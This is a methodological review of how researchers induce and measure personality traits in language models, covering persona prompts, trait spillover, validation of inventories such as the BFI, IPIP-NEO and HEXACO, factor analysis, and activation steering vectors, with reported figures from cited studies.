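*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models a persona that was either agreeable or high in self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. It measured the Big Five with the BFI and self-regulation with a separate questionnaire, and repeated the test with three ways of writing the persona.

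For each way of writing the persona, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict from the six trait scores whether a set of answers came from the persona or the default. A positive coefficient means that a higher score on that trait makes the persona more likely.

| Score | Coefficient for the self-regulation persona |
|---|---|
| Self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.2 to 4.8 |
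| Agreeableness | –1.1 to –1.8 |
| Openness | –2.2 to –2.8 |

Conscientiousness thus distinguished the self-regulation persona better than self-regulation did. This may be partly because the two concepts overlap, since self-discipline is a facet of conscientiousness in the IPIP-NEO. A strict test of selectivity needs traits that differ in meaning. Otherwise, the researcher may mistake a shift in the intended trait, measured under another name, for spillover.

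The negative coefficients are more surprising because, without a persona, instruction-tuned models that scored higher on self-regulation also tended to score higher on agreeableness and openness. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the self-regulation persona reduced agreeableness and openness, breaking the usual pattern. The agreeableness persona was more selective, with a coefficient of 3.6 to 4.4 on agreeableness and no consistent effect on self-regulation.

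However, these coefficients don't measure how far each average score shifted, because the regression used all six scores together. The coefficient for agreeableness describes what a higher agreeableness score adds once the other five are known. It could be negative even if average agreeableness stayed the same or rose slightly, as long as it rose less than expected from the increase in conscientiousness. A grid of average shifts would show whether the two traits really fell.

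### Spillover when researchers steer activations

Researchers who add trait vectors to a model's activations have run into the same problem. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) tuned one trait, said that others had probably also changed, and left measuring them to future work. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report that simply adding several trait vectors at once fails because the vectors interfere with one another. Their method makes the vectors orthogonal (at right angles), so that moving along one involves no movement along another.

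How far the original directions overlap is less clear. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found approximately orthogonal directions for the Big Five in Llama 3.3 70B. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found substantial overlap in two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model of about the same size. They conclude that the traits are slightly coupled and that this limits independent control. Ren and colleagues cite this study as evidence that interference can persist after the vectors have been made orthogonal. Orthogonality therefore can't replace a grid of measured scores, because later layers can still combine the vectors' effects.

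*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) did measure the other traits. Where scores changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength, each vector affected its own trait most. The study compared the off-target shifts with the "Big Two", a theory that groups the five traits in people into stability (conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). The shifts went in the predicted direction in only 46.15% of cases, and no model matched every prediction. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as predicted in 10 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as they should, in just one.

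### Comparing the relations among traits with those in people

Feng and colleagues examined these relations for prompted personas in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, using the six HEXACO traits. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each prompt asked the model to act as someone with four characteristics, such as forgiving wrongs they had suffered and judging others leniently. The models then answered a 100-item HEXACO inventory. The descriptions in the prompts came from the definitions of the facets that the inventory measures, so they shared much of the inventory's content.

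The human data came from 25,914 people in 16 countries and regions. For the first comparison, Feng and colleagues drew 100 people from each of five regions and calculated the correlation between every pair of traits. Six traits form 15 pairs. They did the same for each model across its personas and compared the results in three ways:

- **Matrix correlation** is the correlation between the model's 15 values and the human ones. It is high if the pairs that are most strongly related in people are also the most strongly related in the model.
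- **Frobenius distance** is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables of correlations, so identical tables have a distance of 0.
- **Sign agreement** is the share of the 15 pairs that have the same sign in both.

Two groups of people don't match perfectly either, partly because correlations from 100 people are imprecise. Comparing human groups gave a matrix correlation of 0.558, a distance of 0.820 and a sign agreement of 0.719. The researchers treated these values as the best a model could be expected to achieve. DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest on matrix correlation (0.432) and distance (0.882), and GPT-4o mini on sign agreement (0.691). Llama 3.1 8B had a matrix correlation of only 0.056 and a distance of 1.127.

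A low matrix correlation has more than one possible cause. The researchers set the traits independently, so a model that changed exactly what its prompt requested would produce trait correlations near zero, unlike the human ones. Feng and colleagues also point out that this comparison does not distinguish failing to move the target trait from moving the other traits in ways that people's traits do not move.

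Their second analysis separates the two by dividing each off-target change by the change in the target:

coupling = change in the other trait ÷ change in the target trait

Both changes are measured from the model's default and expressed in human standard deviations. In an invented example, a persona raises extraversion by 1.5 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.6, so the coupling is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. If people who are one standard deviation more extraverted are on average 0.1 standard deviations more agreeable, the model's error for this pair is 0.3. The table gives the average error and the cosine similarity between the model's couplings and the human ones. A cosine near 1 would mean that the other traits moved in the human pattern, and a negative cosine would mean that they mostly moved in the opposite direction.

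| Model | Error, low personas | Error, high personas | Cosine, low personas | Cosine, high personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.55 | –0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.55 | –0.11 |

Low personas were more human-like than high ones in all three models. In GPT-4o mini, the difference was largest for conscientiousness, with an error of 0.02 for the low persona and 1.07 for the high one.

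The figures for Llama 3.1 8B leave out conscientiousness because the high persona raised it by only 0.008 standard deviations. Dividing by such a small number would make the coupling meaningless, so the researchers had decided to exclude any target that moved by 0.05 or less. The confidence interval for this change ran from –0.264 to 0.291, which includes zero, so their statement that all three models followed every single-trait instruction also needs qualifying.

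Small changes in the target trait could explain part of the difference between high and low personas. If a model's default is already close to the high end, a high persona moves the target trait only slightly, and dividing by that small change inflates the coupling. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the division, using the differences between people in the lower, middle and upper thirds of each trait. The high personas still did worse, but the samples were small, with 15 completed questionnaires per condition and only 10 usable ones for Llama's default, which sometimes refused to answer.

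The study suggests that moving a trait on request and reproducing its relations with other traits are separate abilities. It tested only short prompts with three levels per trait. Also, the human figures describe differences between people, while the model figures describe the effects of changing a prompt. No one knows whether making a person more extraverted would also make them more agreeable by as much as the correlation suggests.

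### Attributes the persona does not mention

If a persona prompt mentions only extraversion, the model has no instruction about agreeableness, and a shift in that trait breaks no rule. Ren and colleagues therefore tested whether models can keep an attribute stable when the prompt specifies it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, they gave a simulated user a high or low preference for risk and had the model choose between products that differed only in, for example, colour. The prompt dealt with colour in one of three ways:

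| Version | Statement about colour |
|---|---|
| Bare | None |
| Directional | The user strongly prefers muted finishes |
| Neutral | The user has no consistent leaning |

They define neutrality as invariance, which doesn't require an even split between the options. A user with no preference might choose the muted phone case 90% of the time, perhaps because it comes first in the list. What matters is that the percentage stays the same when the user's attitude to risk changes. The measure is the total variation distance between the choices of the high-risk and low-risk users, which for two options is simply the difference in probability:

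sensitivity = |probability of an option for the high-risk user − its probability for the low-risk user|

If the model chooses the vivid case with probability 0.70 for one user and 0.45 for the other (invented figures), the sensitivity is the distance between the two, 0.25. Ren and colleagues counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. They calculated the distance separately for each order and labelling of the options so that shifts in opposite directions could not cancel out.

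To check that the risk persona still worked, the researchers also tested it on separate tasks in which risk should matter, such as choosing between sales regions with stable or variable sales. Target retention is the effect of the risk persona on these tasks when the prompt includes a statement about colour, divided by its effect without the statement. A value of 1 means the statement did not weaken the persona.

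The main test used 477 simulated decision situations and five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Choices shifted in at most 3.6% of situations with a directional statement, compared with 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, with a neutral one. On 160 newly written items, which also covered the influence of patience on preferences for sound and layout, choices still shifted on 51% to 81% of items with neutral statements. Target retention under neutral statements stayed close to 1, so the persona itself was working.

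When choices shifted under both the bare and the neutral prompt, they shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. The association between risk and colour therefore still affected choices even when the models were told that the user had no preference. In 515 of the 800 tests on new items, the models reported the neutral preference with at least 90% accuracy but still shifted their choices.

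In Qwen3-32B, one set of directional statements reduced target retention to 0.822, because telling the model that the user liked muted colours also made it less willing to choose risky sales regions. A researcher who fixes every other trait at a definite level may therefore weaken the induction under study.

Ren and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. When they blocked attention to the risk description while the model compared the options, sensitivity on unrelated choices fell by 72% to 88%. But the model also uses this attention to apply the persona where it should. Blocking a fifth of the relevant components lowered average sensitivity from 0.328 to 0.096, but it also lowered target retention to 0.518.

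A persona study can adapt this design to an inventory. Along with "extremely talkative" and the other high adjectives for extraversion, the prompt could include the level 5 wording for agreeableness, such as "neither unkind nor kind". If agreeableness still differs between the high and low extraversion personas, the model has not kept it neutral. The rates above may not apply to such a test, because inventory ratings may behave differently from choices between two products.

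### Literal obedience, stereotypes and human-like relations

Zero spillover is the right standard for attributing a later change in behaviour to one trait, but not for simulating people, because the Big Five are weakly correlated in humans. If people who are one standard deviation more extraverted differ by an average of 0.2 standard deviations on each other trait, a persona that raises extraversion by 3 standard deviations should move the others by 0.6. Its selectivity ratio would be 5, and a ratio of 50 would match the human correlations less closely.

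If the other traits don't move at all, the model may only be following its prompt literally, changing only its answers to items about the named trait. Human-like spillover into other traits doesn't establish a disposition either, because the model may have learned from its training text that outgoing people are also cheerful and adventurous, and may add these qualities whenever it plays an outgoing person. Such stereotypes should often be stronger than the real relations between traits. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 imitated real individuals and produced more sharply structured profiles than those people had.

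Experiments by Ren and colleagues also point to learned associations. The link between risk and colour persisted when they replaced the trait's name with an invented label and described the trait through examples of behaviour. It also persisted when they gave examples in which the two attributes were unrelated, and it followed the tendencies of the base models, before any instruction tuning.

The most informative comparison is between the persona's shifts in untargeted traits, the model's predictions about such a person, and data from real people. The model has to make these predictions without a persona, and they have to cover the whole inventory for both a highly extraverted and a highly introverted person. The useful trait pairs are those where the predictions differ clearly from the human data. For example, suppose people who are one standard deviation more extraverted are 0.1 higher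 in openness, but the model predicts 0.6.

| Openness shift per unit of extraversion under the persona | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| About 0 | Literal obedience |
| About 0.6 | A learned stereotype |
| About 0.1 | Relations like those in people |

The researcher needs many pairs and several wordings of each persona, since noise in a single pair could easily turn 0.1 into 0. The researcher can also add neutral statements about the other traits. A model that follows its prompt literally should then show no spillover, but a strong stereotype may persist, as the association between risk and colour did. Even a close match with the human data would be ambiguous, because a model could have learned accurate relations among traits from text and still apply them only when a prompt asks it to play a character.

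## Using induced personas to validate the inventory

Researchers also use personas to test the inventory itself. They have a model answer it in the role of many different characters, treat the characters as a sample of people, and compute the statistics that psychologists use to validate a test. If the scores are reliable, agree across inventories, and group into the expected traits, the researchers conclude that the inventory works on models.

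Researchers need the personas because a model's answers hardly vary without them. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas at three temperatures. Most items received the same rating every time, so correlations between those items could not be calculated.

### The study with 1,250 simulated respondents

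Serapio-García and colleagues carried out this kind of validation on 18 models. Each of their 1,250 simulated respondents, built from 50 biographies and 25 combinations of wording, rated 419 items. The IPIP-NEO supplied 300 of these and the BFI 44. The other 75 came from 11 scales that measure something related to the Big Five in people:

| Trait | Scales that should correlate with it |
|---|---|
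| Extraversion | Positive emotion, negative emotion |
| Agreeableness | Physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger, hostility |
| Conscientiousness | Valuing achievement, conformity and security |
| Neuroticism | The same two emotion scales as extraversion |
| Openness | Confidence in one's creativity, importance of creativity to one's identity |

The researchers first tested reliability. Their best-known measure was Cronbach's alpha, which for a scale of *k* items is

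alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1. The study required alpha and two related measures to each be at least 0.70. It also required scores for the same trait on the two inventories to correlate at 0.60 or more, and to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average.

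The table gives average correlations between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for some of the models.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
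| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 | –0.02 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 | –0.24 |

The base models failed, and the larger instruction-tuned models mostly passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the study needed both requirements. Its two scores for each trait agreed well, but respondents who scored high on one trait also tended to score unusually high or low on the others.

Reliability followed a similar pattern, with alpha on the IPIP-NEO ranging from 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B and from –0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. But any one such correlation is weak evidence of validity, because even the base PaLM 62B showed a good relation between agreeableness and the aggression scales, although its inventory scores failed the other checks.

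### How much the biographies give away

Most of the biographies describe jobs, families and tastes, and none was written to set a trait level. "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli," for example, doesn't specify how extraverted the model should be. If two inventories still give similar extraversion scores for that persona, the model can't have matched an adjective in the prompt to the same adjective in an item. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the inventory than a study that validates it with trait prompts.

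A few biographies do reveal traits, however. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family. Another says people notice how organized they are, a third rarely goes out because of depression and anxiety, and a fourth parties hard in Atlanta's clubs. With only 50 biographies, a few extreme ones can raise a correlation considerably. A researcher repeating the study could remove these biographies and see how far the correlations fall.

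The 1,250 respondents are also not independent, because each of the 50 biographies appears 25 times with slightly different instructions. Two of the biographies describe the same widow, who hopes to become a famous photographer. If all 1,250 respondents were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.89 to 0.91. With 50 independent respondents, it would be about 0.83 to 0.94. GPT-4o would still pass comfortably, but small differences between models may be due to chance.

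Shared wording may also contribute to the agreement. Each respondent saw the same introductory phrase and a parallel version of the rating scale in both inventories, so wording that pushes ratings toward one end could move both scores together. Averaging each biography's scores over its 25 versions, then correlating the 50 averages, would remove most of this effect. It would also avoid counting versions of the same biography as independent respondents.

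### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To compare these correlations, Serapio-García and colleagues used a framework that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Its central tool, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Five traits measured by two inventories produce ten scores and 45 correlations:

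- 5 between scores for the same trait on different inventories
- 20 between scores for different traits on different inventories
- 20 between scores for different traits on the same inventory

The first five correlations should be high, and each should be higher than the others in its row and column. If two different traits correlate more strongly on one inventory than the same trait does across inventories, the scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

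Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be independent, since agreement between very similar methods proves little. An inventory and a record of how often someone speaks in meetings would be a good pair. The IPIP-NEO and the BFI differ in length and style, but both ask for ratings of short statements on a five-point scale, so Serapio-García and colleagues added the comparison with social media posts.

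### Why a model that only reads its prompt can pass

Suppose a researcher writes many prompts, each setting all five traits to levels chosen independently. The model has no general tendency of any kind. For each item, it looks up the requested level in the prompt and gives a rating to match, with some random error. For any one trait, the two scores are then

IPIP-NEO score = requested level + error 1

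BFI score = requested level + error 2

Let the requested level have a variance of 1 across prompts and each error a variance of 0.1, with the errors independent of everything else. Each score has a variance of 1.1. The only thing the two scores share is the requested level, so their covariance is 1, and

correlation for the same trait = 1 ÷ (√1.1 × √1.1) = 1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91

The requested levels of different traits are independent, so the covariance and correlation are 0. The model passes the multitrait-multimethod test almost perfectly and separates traits better than any model in the study.

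It would pass the other tests too. If the errors are independent across items and equally large, alpha is also 0.91, which Serapio-García and colleagues class as excellent. Only items for the same trait share a requested level, so a factor analysis would clearly separate the five traits. If the model has also learned that conscientious people value achievement, its answers will show that correlation too.

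This imaginary model is plausible, because several of the models Han and colleagues tested could produce a requested BFI score without error.

The same argument extends to the biographies. The model has to infer trait levels from a job and a favourite food, and the levels it infers for different traits may be related. A model that infers that truck drivers are both reserved and closed to new experience will link extraversion with openness. The errors need a variance of about 0.11 to reproduce GPT-4o's average of 0.90 for the same trait, and the inferred levels have to correlate at about 0.47 to reproduce its average of 0.42 for different traits. These two assumptions are enough to generate GPT-4o's row in the table.

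Guessing consistently is harder than looking up an adjective, though. The correlation of 0.90 shows that GPT-4o forms nearly the same picture of a person whether it reads 300 statements about habits or 44 about characteristics, even though each rating comes from a separate prompt. It doesn't show whether that picture would guide anything besides questionnaire answers.

### Factor structure under personas

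Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of dimensions that account for the correlations among items. An item's loading on a dimension shows how strongly the two are related. When people take the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, each item loads mainly on the trait it is meant to measure, and the reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign.

Sühr and colleagues tested whether the same structure appears in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They gave each model 100 personas made of a few short statements, such as being vegan and practising yoga every day, and analysed the responses with principal component analysis, a closely related method. None of the models produced five clean groups of items. GPT-4 partly separated positively keyed from reverse-keyed items, and the other two hardly did. In a separate test without personas, all three models leaned toward agreeing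 with both a statement and its opposite, although GPT-4's lean was within the human range.

The researchers then fitted statistical models that specify in advance which items belong together. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well such a model fits the data, and a value of at least 0.95 is usually considered acceptable. The figures below come from the condition in which the language models saw their earlier answers.

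| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 had a higher alpha than people but a much worse fit. Alpha can be high even if the items of a scale reflect several different things, so a high alpha is not evidence that they measure one trait. Alpha also rises with the length of the scale. If the average correlation between items is 0.1, alpha is about 0.87 for 60 items and 0.47 for eight.

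The human data missed the 0.95 threshold too, and the human figure for all five traits came from a different inventory. The clearest difference appeared when the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, which raised the fit to 0.90 for people but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4. Accounting for a general tendency to agree made the human fit acceptable or nearly so, but the same analysis produced no solution for any of the language models.

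Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 does not measure the same thing in these models as in people. The choice of personas may partly explain this result. A hundred personas is a small sample for a 60-item inventory, and personas described by their hobbies may not vary in five independent ways. The models are also from 2023.

Serapio-García and colleagues had better results with larger models. In an exploratory analysis, over 72% of IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. But they warned that repeating each persona with small changes in wording does not create the random variation between individuals that factor analysis needs. They also argued that the factor structure did not need checking as long as the scores were reliable and passed the other validity tests. That argument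 is hard to accept because Mixtral's scores for the same trait correlated at 0.80 across the two inventories, even though most of its items did not group as expected.

### When the personas change, so do the correlations

de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, did find a clear five-part structure. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, a job and three short phrases of description. A newer version of GPT-4 then completed the BFI-10, a ten-item version of the BFI, ten times for each person, with the items in random order. Every item loaded strongly on its own trait, with an average loading of 0.92, and weakly on the others.

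Their procedure was easier to pass than the one Sühr and colleagues used. The BFI-10 has only two items per trait, usually a statement and its near opposite, and the researchers gave GPT-4 all ten items together. They also averaged out much of the noise by repeating the test.

The prompt asked GPT-4 to imagine a person and "rate this person / complete the questionnaire for this person", which is close to the prediction condition used as a control for persona prompts. A five-part structure can therefore appear when the model is mainly judging someone else from a description.

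The correlations between traits matched human results less well. The table shows some of GPT-4's correlations beside published human ones, including correlations with two traits from other questionnaires.

| Pair of traits | GPT-4's personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | –0.72 | –0.43 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | –0.26 | 0.21 |
| Neuroticism and openness | 0.29 | –0.12 |
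| Extraversion and psychopathy | 0.50 | 0.01 |

de Winter and colleagues then generated four more sets of 2,000 personas. In two sets they asked for realistic people, in a third for realistic people described in Big Five terms, and in the fourth for film characters such as Indiana Jones. The realistic people gave correlations similar to those of the original set. The other two sets departed further from them, and both also had slightly cleaner factor structures, with average loadings of 0.94 and 0.95. Putting the vocabulary of the test into the personas thus made the test look better.

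Film characters probably helped because they are extreme. The standard deviation of their psychopathy scores was 10.19, compared with 2.48 in the original set, so their variance was about 17 times as large. The effect on validity statistics follows from the earlier derivation:

correlation for the same trait = persona variance ÷ (persona variance + error variance)

With a persona variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the correlation is 0.67. If the researcher chooses more extreme personas and the persona variance rises to 17, the correlation rises to 0.97, even though the inventory, the model and the error variance are unchanged.

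Human studies have this problem too, since correlations are lower in a sample with little variation in a trait. But psychologists can try to draw a sample that represents a known population. There is no natural population of personas, so a validity coefficient from a persona study is always specific to the set of personas used. Researchers should publish that set and repeat the analysis with at least one other set written by a different method.

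### When the respondents are different models

Many people who give inventories to language models want to compare the models, so the relevant variation for them is between models.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested five Big Five inventories with 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items were suitable for language models. The original items fell short, but items adapted for models could reach an adequate standard. Even with the best inventory, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of 0.92 or higher.

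The models therefore differed little, and mostly along a single dimension. That dimension could be social desirability, because Zierahn and colleagues found that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour to what its developers want, systematically shifted scores toward desirable traits. It could also be response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found explained much of the variation between models.

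These results are consistent with the correlations of 0.90 from personas. If personas have a variance of 1 and models a variance of 0.05, an inventory with an error variance of 0.1 will give correlations of 0.91 across personas and 0.33 across models. So an inventory can distinguish a shy GPT-4o persona from an outgoing one and still be nearly useless for deciding whether GPT-4o is more outgoing than Claude.

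Comparing models also requires measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues explain with a condition on the answers:

probability of an answer, given trait level and group = probability of that answer, given trait level

Two respondents with the same level of extraversion should be equally likely to agree with "Is talkative", whichever group they belong to. If one model's personas are more likely to agree than another's at the same trait level, the two models' scores are not comparable. A validation study that uses a single model's personas has only one group, so it can't test for this difference.

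Similar doubts apply to other kinds of test. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, evaluated tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that tests designed for people cannot be applied to language models without adaptation.

### Correlations that come from the meaning of the items

Even a close match between persona data and human data may be weak evidence about traits. "Worry about things" and "Get stressed out easily" describe nearly the same kind of person, so anyone who understands both can predict that people who agree with one will tend to agree with the other. A model that rates statements by their meaning will reproduce much of the human pattern for the same reason.

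de Winter and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 had merely memorised typical answers to the BFI-10. They thought this unlikely to be a major problem, because the BFI-10 scores also correlated sensibly with scores from other questionnaires, which the model had answered in separate prompts. This is a good argument against memorised answers but not against semantic knowledge. A model needs no memory of any questionnaire to infer that an outgoing person probably likes wild parties.

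A researcher can estimate how much meaning contributes with the embeddings already used to measure overlap between prompt and inventory. For every pair of items, the researcher records three values: the similarity of their embeddings, the size of their correlation across personas, and the size of their correlation in people. Signs are best ignored here, because embedding models often place opposites close together. A partial correlation then measures how well the persona data match the human data once similarity of meaning has been taken into account:

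partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₃) ÷ √((1 − *r*₂²) × (1 − *r*₃²))

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between the persona values and the human values, *r*₂ is the correlation between the persona values and similarity of meaning, and *r*₃ is the correlation between the human values and similarity of meaning. With invented values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the partial correlation is 0.25, so most of the apparent match could come from the wording of the items. The result depends on the quality of the embeddings, so a low value is more informative if several embedding models produce one.

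### New inventories for language models

Researchers dissatisfied with human inventories have designed instruments for models, such as the Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment from *LMLPA* (2024). Induced personas are a tempting way to validate a new instrument because the researcher knows what each persona is supposed to be like. Jiang and colleagues already used them to validate their Machine Personality Inventory.

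The risk is greatest when researchers also use the personas to choose the items. Suppose they write 200 items and keep the 50 whose ratings differ most between high and low personas. The selection will favour items that resemble the persona prompts, since those are the easiest to answer from the prompt. The inventory's scores will therefore agree very closely with the levels assigned to those same personas. At a minimum, the researchers should validate the inventory on personas that someone else wrote in a different style, and report how many of the original items they would have kept if they had used those personas for the selection.

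### What induced personas can test

Personas are most useful for finding faults in an inventory. If a model clearly follows a persona elsewhere but its scores on one scale don't change, something is wrong with the scale or how the researcher administers it. The table lists faults this method can reveal.

| Possible fault | Sign of it in the persona data |
|---|---|
| An item has the wrong key | Its counted value falls when the other items on the scale rise |
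| An item is insensitive | Its rating is the same under high and low personas |
| An item belongs to another trait | It moves more when the persona targets that trait |
| The scale has too little room | Scores reach the end before the target level does |
| The instructions confuse the model | Scores depend more on wording than on the persona |

Keying errors are easy to make, but comparing induced personas makes them easy to find. Suppose a model rates "Keep in the background" 1 as an extravert and 5 as an introvert. With the right key, the item's score is 4 points higher for the extravert than for the introvert, and with the wrong key it is 4 points lower. If the scale has three other items that each score 4 points higher for the extravert, this one error cuts the difference in the average from 4 points to 2. The scale would still appear to work, so the researcher has to check each item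 separately.

Insensitive items also occur in practice. Serapio-García and colleagues had to remove two items before they could calculate reliability for Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, because the model gave each one the same rating for all 1,250 prompts. Those prompts contained only biographies. Explicit high and low personas would show whether the model can change its answers to these items.

An inventory that passes these tests can be used to check whether a persona prompt changed a model's self-report. Passing does not show that the score reflects a general disposition, because a model that takes its answers only from the prompt would also pass. Testing personas within one model also cannot establish that scores are comparable between models, or that a score of 4 means the same for a model as for a person. Supporting those claims requires respondents whose trait levels do not come from the prompt,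 or measures other than ratings of statements.

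## Steering internal activations instead of prompting

In an activation steering study, the steered and unsteered models read the same items under the same instructions, which need not name the trait, so any difference in their scores must come from the steering vector. This makes steering an attractive way to test whether persona scores merely reflect instruction-following, provided that the vector doesn't itself encode the instruction.

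### How researchers make a trait vector

The usual recipe compares a model's activations when it expresses a trait with its activations when it doesn't. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. They made separate vectors for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait:

1. Another language model wrote five pairs of system prompts for each vector. For low openness, one prompt in a pair asked for traditional and established methods, and the other asked for new and unconventional ones.
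2. Qwen answered 20 questions under these prompts, such as how a teacher should design a curriculum, while the researchers recorded its activations.
3. The researchers averaged the activations from each group of answers and subtracted one average from the other.
4. They tried the vector at several layers and kept the layer where it worked best.
5. They removed the contrasting prompts and added a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer while the model wrote new answers.

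In symbols, with *h* for the activation at the chosen layer:

*v* = mean *h* when the trait is expressed − mean *h* when it is suppressed

steered *h* = *h* + α*v*

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. A positive value pushes the output toward the trait, a negative value pushes it away, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. GPT-4.1-mini rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly answers steered with α at 1 expressed the intended trait. The average rating across the ten vectors was 50.5 at layer 5, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. For the carelessness vector, the rating was 84.4 at layer 20 but at most 17.5 at the other four layers tested, so a researcher who tried only layer 15 would have concluded that steering can't make this model careless.

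*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had inventory scores for 406 characters, so it used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted those scores. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* used 1,000 short first-person statements per trait, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. It halved the difference between the two groups' average activations, so that a coefficient of 1 covers the distance from the midpoint to one group's average. This makes coefficients comparable across layers, where activations can differ greatly in size.

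### What happens to inventory scores

Feng, Zhao and colleagues report that BFI-44 scores rose almost linearly as the coefficient went from −1 to 2, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. To produce these scores, GPT-4o turned each item into a scenario, the steered model wrote what it would do, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers chose this method over self-reports because models' self-reports often differ from their behaviour. The result is therefore evidence about the text that steered models write and doesn't show that they would rate themselves differently on items such as "is talkative".

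A correlation above 0.9 can also occur when the relationship is curved. In the separate ratings from 0 to 100, the vector toward nervousness produced scores of 6.6, 13.0, 45.6 and 96.8 at coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2. The score rose eight times as much in the last step as in the first, yet its correlation with the coefficient is still about 0.95. Some vectors had little effect. The one toward self-interest raised its rating only from 7.7 to 20.8 at the highest coefficient, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training.

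*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had Llama 3.3 70B choose the five statements that fitted it best from ten actual inventory statements, five extraverted and five introverted. With the most reliable vector, raising the coefficient moved the model's choices from one end to the other, always in the same direction but in jumps. Five of the ten statements came from the inventory used to derive the vectors, so the test was only partly independent of the vectors. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any coefficient, and the model kept choosing extraverted statements. Answers to open-ended questions also changed little on inspection.

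The same directions were much better at detecting traits than at changing them. They clearly separated adjectives that fit a trait from those that contradict it, especially in the middle and late layers. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), two directions at the same layer predicted their traits equally well, but only one could steer the model. An activation can contain information about a trait that later layers don't use, so researchers have to test whether a vector steers the model by adding it to the activations.

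Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, gave three steered models a conventional questionnaire that scores eight styles of perceiving and judging, derived from the psychologist Carl Jung, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.6 on "extraverted feeling" without steering, and steering at layer 7 moved that score as low as 39.7 and as high as 92.4. In Qwen3-8B, steering moved "introverted feeling" only between 65.2 and 74.9. Steering can therefore change self-reports, but the size of the change varies widely with the model and the trait.

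### Directions that are not independent

Steering one trait can change others because their vectors overlap, as Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found in two smaller models. Feng, Zhao and colleagues also found overlap between words from different Big Five traits, although they describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal. The cosine similarity was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". They think these similarities reflect associations and stereotypes in the training text.

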